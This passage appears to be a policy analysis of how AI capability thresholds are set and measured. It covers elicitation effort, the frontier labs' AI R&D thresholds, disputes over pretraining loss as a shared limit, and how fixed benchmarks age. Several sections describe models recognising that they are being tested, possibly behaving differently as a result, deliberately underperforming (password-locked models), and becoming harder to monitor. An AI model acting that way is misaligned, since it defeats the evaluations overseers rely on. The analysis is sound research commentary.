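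The most demanding part of the code covers elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model, and they must at least match the effort of the people who might misuse it. For example, if the risk is a criminal gang with a month and a few thousand dollars of computing time, spending an afternoon asking the model simple questions would not satisfy the code.

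Elicitation can change a score a lot. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested seven models on simulated computer networks, including one that took 32 steps to break into fully. Raising each model's budget of tokens for reasoning and actions from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

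If a rule required safeguards for any model able to complete 12 of the 32 steps, the choice of budget could decide whether the rule applied, because a model that completed 10 steps on the smaller budget might complete 16 on the larger one. Elicitation also keeps improving after a model's release. With better control software written a year later, the model could cross the threshold even though its parameters hadn't changed. Similarly, flour with 2 mg/kg of gluten would become illegal under a best-available-method rule when a laboratory bought a better test.

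### Three thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework describing abilities that call for stronger safeguards. All three include the ability to speed up AI research, because faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner than expected.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for regulators in California and the EU, and said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's latest framework is the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April.

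| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability in words | "double the rate of progress", plausibly because of AI, or models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost | High level: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical level: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", in the wording of version 3.0 |
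| Evidence | Observed or expected trends in overall capability, and any tests the company considers useful | Automated tests that stand in for the ability, then more detailed studies | Early-warning tests, each with a score that triggers an alert |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

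The companies' tests cover only part of what their frameworks describe. OpenAI's evidence for GPT-5 in 2025 included machine-learning competitions, attempts to reproduce published papers, and 20 problems that had each delayed one of its own projects by at least a day. Google DeepMind has used RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks written by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. A high score on such tasks suggests that a model could be a useful assistant, but it doesn't measure how much faster a whole company is working.

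None of the three companies has to give notice before it changes its tests. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy itself, and the company publishes the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. California requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days and give reasons for it, and signatories of the EU code must send updates to the Commission's AI Office within five working days. But if a framework names no tests, the company can replace all of its tests without changing the framework. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

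The early frameworks were more specific. Anthropic's first version set its tests in advance, required testers to use 1% of the training compute for elicitation, and kept a sixfold buffer in "effective compute". Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so 10²⁵ operations with a method twice as efficient count as 2 × 10²⁵. Since the company retested after every fourfold increase, a model that had just passed should have faced another test before it became dangerous. OpenAI's first framework called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's aimed for one after every sixfold increase. All three companies later dropped these figures.

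Anthropic explained in 2024 that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Under the 2024 version, its testers instead had to match the effort they expected from potential attackers and estimate informally how much further research would improve a model's performance. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, given how long EPA took with PCBs. But it is harder for an outsider to check whether the company correctly imagined an attacker than it would have been to check whether it had spent 1% of its compute. In the current version, which is even less specific, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

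### Had Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much can change while the central word, "double", stays the same. Let g be the factor by which effective compute normally grows in a year. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years into one, so the threshold is g². Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took its baseline from 2018 to 2024, when it estimated growth of about 35-fold a year:

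35² ≈ 1,000-fold in a year

Version 3.4 instead uses the fastest rate of progress that Anthropic has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. Its worked example has a baseline of 9-fold:

9² = 81-fold in a year

The second figure is only an illustration, and the current threshold refers to overall capabilities, not effective compute alone. Still, 100-fold growth in a year would have been a tenth of what the old definition required, and it would comfortably exceed the new threshold if the baseline were 9.

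The other part of the threshold, by contrast, became harder to meet. In 2025, a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher was enough to require stronger safeguards. To meet this part of the threshold in the current version, models must be able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost.

In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research only enough to offset other things slowing it down. For example, progress might fall to half its normal rate without AI because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace, but the overall rate would be unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that the two effects might continue to cancel out. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

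A month later, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

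METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

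Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and in early November it said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November, it had published a technical report saying that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

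Both statements can be true, because the definition covers progress that the company expects as well as progress it has observed. Unlike a limit on mercury or gluten, this threshold requires comparing a trend inside a company with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. No outside laboratory can sample that trend, and nearly all the evidence belongs to the company.

The consequences are also milder than those of a failed gluten test, because crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry at that point, but says that Anthropic can't commit to following them on its own. Anthropic promises an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and has had important information redacted. It also promises to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors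 and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

### Effort and comparison

A developer that puts more effort into elicitation is more likely to find an ability that requires expensive safeguards. It therefore has some reason to stop early, just as a factory has some reason to prefer an insensitive mercury test. The frameworks discourage this. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for tests with the "best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. But the company decides what is available and when its testers have done enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that framework's latest update, considered the update an improvement overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgment and lack of outside accountability.

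Companies are also hard to compare with one another. A developer progressing at three times its earlier pace would probably be over Anthropic's threshold but short of the fivefold speed-up at OpenAI's critical level, while Google DeepMind would have to decide whether "substantially" applied. The levels also change. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions in September 2025 to focus on the most critical threats, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some areas. The same update merged AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, so even one company's results are hard to follow from year to year.

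Better tests may not come quickly enough to help. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities of public models relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the substances covered by food and water rules, an AI model can detect that it is being tested and may act differently as a result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to deceive a user or get around a restriction.

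Anthropic has a much lower figure for the same model because it measured something narrower. Its investigators used tools that read some of a model's internal states, and counted only the transcripts in which a belief about being tested seemed to influence a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), gives the share as 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32 to 36% for three earlier models. How often a model recognises a test is therefore partly a method-defined quantity, like loss on drying.

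Neither figure shows how much the model's behaviour changed. The same post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the size of the effect, or even its direction. A model that detects signs of being watched might behave better, which would make it look safer than it is, but it could also take more risks if it treats the scenario as unreal. The most direct check is to run the same task with and without the clues that reveal a test, though removing every clue is difficult.

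For a capability threshold, the corresponding worry is that a model will deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability. The 96% figure is not evidence of this, since it comes from tests of behaviour rather than ability. Some evidence suggests that testers could overcome such deliberate underperformance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. But those models weren't trying to outwit anyone, and testers may have no good demonstrations of a skill that few people have.

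Testers often learn that a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, but this method may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. If models wrote down less of their reasoning, the share of cases with visible recognition could fall even if models were recognising tests more often. In its August report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk assessment the possibility that test recognition is more common than the company believes.

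### Margins, records and outside evaluators

One way to deal with weak elicitation is to act before a test shows that a model has reached the threshold. The EU code asks signatories for a safety margin that allows for underestimated abilities and for improvements after the test, and Google DeepMind's alert scores have a similar purpose. WADA's decision limit for salbutamol adds 1.64 times the uncertainty to the threshold, so that the athlete gets the benefit of the doubt. A safety rule can subtract it instead:

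warning level = threshold − 1.64 × uncertainty

If the threshold is a doubling of progress and the uncertainty is 0.3, a figure invented for this example, the warning level is 2 − 0.49, or about 1.5. METR's calculation of 1.97 would be far above that level, so nobody would need to argue about whether it is really less than 2. This method would cause more false alarms, since a company whose true factor was 1.5 would set off the warning about half the time. Nobody yet knows the uncertainty, either. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to predict how large the buffer should be.

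Written records of elicitation are more immediately practical. Testers could report the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts, any extra training and the model version, much as a laboratory reports its detection limit beside a result of "not detected". The EU code already requires signatories to describe their evaluations to the AI Office and include sample prompts and answers. With these records, a regulator could see that one company had allowed 10 million tokens and another 100 million, but would still have to decide which was enough.

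Outside evaluators can check the developer's judgement as well as its records. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

But evaluators see only what the developer lets them see. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 through the ordinary programming interface, with some additional information from Anthropic, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much deeper access to internal information. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found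 most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers catch up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but the public can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge its compliance or if there are signs of a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model for this evaluation, and the developer would then no longer control how much effort goes into the testing.

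## Could a single fixed measure limit AI development?

AI companies' safety thresholds are hard to compare because each company words its own and picks its own tests. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that they could all use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's losses and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

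### How to calculate the loss

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Developers then train it further, mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a correct answer or a program that runs. Pretraining loss measures the model before this later training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for all N tokens in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability p and averages them:

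loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss on them would be

(0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303) ÷ 3 = 1.03

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.8, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Because each determines the other, people in the dispute use "loss" and "perplexity" almost interchangeably.

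Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so the better the model predicts a text, the smaller the compressed file can be. Pachocki thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from this process, and that later training mainly makes use of it.

### The common limits

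OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its internal code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company has tracked this loss privately since at least 2019. The middle column below shows each loss as the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token.

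| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 40% | GPT-4o, released in 2024 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Models began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki proposed a series of "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

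He singled out the range from 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolating from recent progress, but he didn't say where the first limit should be, and he wrote that he doesn't know which abilities will appear in that range. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Nobody has worked out a risk level, so a limit of 0.70 would be a precaution, like Europe's limit of 0.1 µg/L for pesticides.

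It is also unclear how much progress a given fall in loss represents. Some parts of any text are unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, so the loss can't reach zero, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows its floor. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, but 15% if it were 0.30.

### Seven times faster

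Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. For a developer at 0.76, the difference in the time needed to reach 0.70 is large:

0.06 ÷ 0.022 = 2.7 years

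0.06 ÷ 0.156 = 0.38 years, or less than five months

The size of the change is uncertain. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and Cotra and colleagues left its unreleased internal model out of the fit. They plotted the models by release date, but the delay between the end of pretraining and release can vary. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code even if they had improved less at everything else.

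The flat part of the curve may matter more for a limit than the steep part. Mowshowitz reads loss as having hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of general capability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. A regulator tracking only loss would have seen almost no change during some of the fastest progress so far.

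### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. This training explains most of their lead over GPT-4o. Kaplan found the same in Anthropic's models. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

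GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a limit. It predicts OpenAI's code better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower on the index. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The index is Anthropic's, so the exact gaps are somewhat suspect, but few people who have used these models would dispute the order.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit would leave untouched. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its pretraining loss and release date. The two together explained 90% of the variation. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best score among open models rose by 13.3:

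6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52%

with a 95% confidence interval from 35 to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the leading companies' models behave like these. Halving it would still be a considerable slowdown. He also found that the type of text made little difference to the result, which weakens Ord's worry about code, at least for open models.

The 52% could be too high or too low. Companies under a cap would move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed loss might speed up. But developers of open models can train them on the answers of stronger closed models, which owe part of their strength to better pretraining. A cap on every developer would remove some of that help.

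Even within pretraining, lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity, because a model that becomes more confident must also become correspondingly more accurate to lower its perplexity. In an invented test with two possible answers to each question, an old model is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.80, while a new one is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice 0.99. The new model has higher perplexity despite being more accurate, because when it is wrong it has given the right answer a probability of only 0.01.

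old model: 0.80 × 0.223 + 0.20 × 1.609 = 0.50

new model: 0.85 × 0.010 + 0.15 × 4.605 = 0.70

The new model knows more, but its few confident mistakes are so costly that it would appear to be further from a limit.

### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can manipulate the number through the training process or the format of the test. Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but a limit on loss would make them want their models to do slightly worse.

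Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text with a Z in it, but could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that. A milder version might be harder to spot. Suppose that one token makes up a thousandth of the test text, and that a developer trains its model to give that token a probability of one in a billion. This adds about

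−ln(10⁻⁹) ÷ 1,000 = 20.7 ÷ 1,000 = 0.021

to the loss, nearly as much as OpenAI's loss used to fall in a year. Doing the same to three such tokens would lift a model from 0.69 to about 0.75 with little effect on most of its work.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch most tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. They are less sure about changes a company might make for honest reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. The choice of training data is probably the largest grey area. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of data and methods from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient.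 They didn't compare the models by loss on a fixed text, because the result would depend on how closely each training set resembled that text. A company might have a good reason to cut the share of code in its data, but doing so would raise its loss on a code test.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) defends pretraining loss as harder to game than most plausible alternatives, although a company that knows the test text can easily sabotage its score. This seems right, because a company can lower its score on a capability test just by trying less hard, whereas raising the loss without harming the model takes deliberate work that leaves traces in the training records.

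### Moving the effort elsewhere

The third objection is about incentives. If companies agree to cap pretraining, Kaplan expects them to scale up reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can also reward deception or rule-breaking that produces them. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then design its successors despite the cap.

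This objection is only partly fair to Pachocki, since he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", but it is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal.

Companies could also keep improving their training methods during the pause without using them on a large model. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company that resumes after a year would have methods worth

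2^(12 ÷ 8) = 2.8

times its old compute, and could catch up quickly. Someone might also steal the methods in the meantime. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers to cap the compute that companies may use, or to make them wait before they put new models to work. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI stores up some sudden progress for later. They still favour the limit, because they expect the time gained to be worth it and think companies could add other restrictions once they had agreed on one.

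Loss has an advantage over the compute thresholds in European and Californian law, because a more efficient training method normally lowers the loss. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around in many possible schemes for slowing development.

### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan proposes using several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others, and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI has published two essays on the subject, one by Pachocki and a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and neither provides for outside checks.

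These measures are closer to the dangers that people worry about. Lorica (2026), who has no stake in either company's proposal, also argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. But these measures are much harder to quantify. Anthropic has struggled to decide whether AI has doubled its own rate of progress, and a model's ability to evade monitoring may be hardest to measure in the models that are best at it. Two honest companies could calculate the loss of the same model on the same text and get the same answer, but they would be unlikely to agree so closely about how much AI had accelerated their research.

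### The same text in two tokenisers

The companies' losses are not yet comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code and uses its own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. One tokeniser may treat "unbelievable" as a single token, while another splits it into three.

Take a text of 1,000 bytes, roughly 1,000 characters, and two invented models that predict it equally well. Each has a total loss of 225 over the whole text. Laboratory A's tokeniser divides the text into 250 tokens and laboratory B's into 330:

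laboratory A: 225 ÷ 250 = 0.90

laboratory B: 225 ÷ 330 = 0.68

Laboratory B would be past a limit of 0.70, while laboratory A would seem years away from it. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy.

The standard correction divides the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser, and converts natural logarithms to bits:

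bits per byte = loss × tokens ÷ (0.693 × bytes)

laboratory A: 0.90 × 250 ÷ 693 = 0.32

laboratory B: 0.68 × 330 ÷ 693 = 0.32

OpenAI's own curve may need this correction, because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't allow for the change. If the new tokeniser used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.90 would equal 0.855 with the old one, a difference of about two years' progress at the pre-2026 rate. This could make progress around 2024 look slower than it was, but it couldn't explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

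Bits per byte can't correct for differences in the text. Repetitive code is easier to predict than original code, so a company with more repetitive code would report a lower loss for an identical model. Kaplan therefore suggests comparing only the slopes of the companies' curves. But the slopes also depend somewhat on the text, because easy text leaves less room for improvement.

### A shared test text

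A common limit would require everyone to use the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put one together fairly easily. It would be harder to keep that text usable for years.

The text would have to stay secret, because a company that knew it could train its model to do badly on that text alone. A leak into the training data would lower the loss and push the company towards the limit, so the company has every reason to avoid one. On an ordinary test, by contrast, a company that trains on the answers gets an undeserved good score. Using several kinds of text would make it harder to train a model to do badly on the measure. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of three datasets each and found that the mixtures agreed closely, while individual datasets agreed less reliably.

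Whoever runs the test also has to protect both the secret text and the company's model. Companies don't usually release the versions of their models that exist before later training, which are among their most valuable secrets. A company that sends such a model out risks theft, and the custodian can't send the text to the company without revealing it. The most practical arrangement is probably for an outside evaluator to bring the text to a sealed computer inside the company, run the test there and take away only the result. The evaluator would also have to check that the model on the computer is the one the company is actually building on.

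A company would have less to hide in one number than in a long report, but it might still object to publishing it. The terms METR negotiated for its October assessment of Anthropic could serve as a starting point. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. For a limit, the custodian would need at least the right to publish whether the company had passed.

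The custodian would also need to replace the text as public writing on the same subjects accumulates, programming languages change, and copies of the fixed text leak. New material may be easier to predict because AI wrote much of it. The custodian could run the same models on the old and new texts for a time and convert the limit, as a regulator can when it replaces a shellfish test. But if three models' losses rose by 5, 8 and 12% on the new text, no single conversion would be right for all of them, and each company would argue for the one that suited it.

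### How other fixed AI tests have aged

Most fixed tests of AI stop being useful within a few years because models reach the top of the scale. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, appeared in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting results.

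SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from public software projects and uses hidden tests to check its repairs. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after experts had reviewed every problem, and companies soon used it as a standard measure of programming ability. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, eighteen months after its release.

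Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One failed any repair that didn't include a function called "get_annotation", a name the model was never given. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the full set, so a model that had never seen the answers might be stuck near 84% however good it was.

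Models had seen some of the answers because the problems and their solutions were public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original repairs or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it correctly recalled which release introduced a setting that the problem required but didn't mention.

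If a law had required safeguards for any model scoring above 85% on this test, a model that was excellent at programming but hadn't seen the answers might never have triggered it, while a weaker model that had memorized them could have. OpenAI now recommends a different test, SWE-bench Pro, but has found some milder contamination there too.

METR's time-horizon suite has reached its ceiling more gradually. A model's time horizon is how long a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. If it completed most of the sixteen-hour tasks and the suite contained few longer ones, METR would have to guess the task length at which the model's success rate fell to 50%.

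METR revised the suite in January 2026, expanding it from 170 to 228 tasks and roughly doubling the number that take eight hours or more. The revision raised some models' time horizons and lowered others', although the models hadn't changed. The suite still can't give reliable figures above about 16 hours. A rule that required safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, would be as hard to enforce with this suite as the American PCB criterion is with Method 608.3. Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive, partly because it requires paying people to do them for comparison.

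A fixed AI test gets worse as models improve because it can no longer tell the strongest ones apart, whereas a chemical test that is never updated still works as well as it did, even if newer tests are better. Lorica notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete. It should remain useful until it nears its floor, which is unknown.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone furthest in writing test scores into its safety rules. Under the framework it published in August 2025, it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. The model also had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests that xAI restricts. An outsider can understand these limits at once, which is more than one can say of "substantially accelerating". But they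 apply to how a finished product behaves, including its filters, and not to what the model can do. A developer could meet the second limit by training the model to refuse requests like those in the test, even if a slightly different wording still got an answer. And one lie in two is a generous allowance.

### Does a capability exist apart from its test?

Pretraining loss, like loss on drying, exists only as the result of a measurement procedure. A different text gives a different figure, and none of the figures is the true one. By contrast, chloramphenicol in a shrimp is there whether or not a laboratory tests for it. Regulators can work with quantities that depend on a procedure, as they have with biochemical oxygen demand, but a legal limit of 0.70 on pretraining loss would have no meaning until the law also named the text and the tokeniser.

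Capability is harder to classify. Whether a model can break into a particular computer network with a given budget is a fact about the model, and a careless tester can get it wrong. It is less clear that general capability is such a fact. Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, a method from school exam design. It gives each model a single ability score and each test a difficulty, choosing both to fit the results as closely as possible. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted this method for its own index, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, and its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. So o3's score of 149 is a position on Anthropic's scale. A different selection of tests would change the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5, and might change the order of some pairs of models.

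Time horizons have a similar problem. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 essay, argues that METR's longer tasks tend to require more specialised knowledge. A short task might be a web search, and a long one a machine-learning project. A model that learned more about machine learning could therefore gain a longer time horizon without getting better at working for a long time. To separate specialised knowledge from the ability to work for a long time, METR would need long tasks that require little expertise and short tasks that require a lot.

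Still, the tests do seem to measure something that exists independently of them. Ivanov could predict scores on Epoch AI's index quite accurately from release dates and losses on ordinary web pages and code, which contain none of the index's questions. This would be a strange coincidence if general capability were only a product of the tests that developers happen to choose. Ranking models is harder when each is better at a different ability. GPT-4.5, for example, predicts text better than o3 but is worse at solving problems. Which model counts as more capable then depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each ability in the index.

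Huang and colleagues could show that the R5 kit mismeasured barley because they had added the barley to the flour themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues could check their elicitation methods in the same way, because they had hidden the ability in their password-locked models. Nobody has yet found a way to run this kind of check on measures of general capability, or of how much AI speeds up a company's research.
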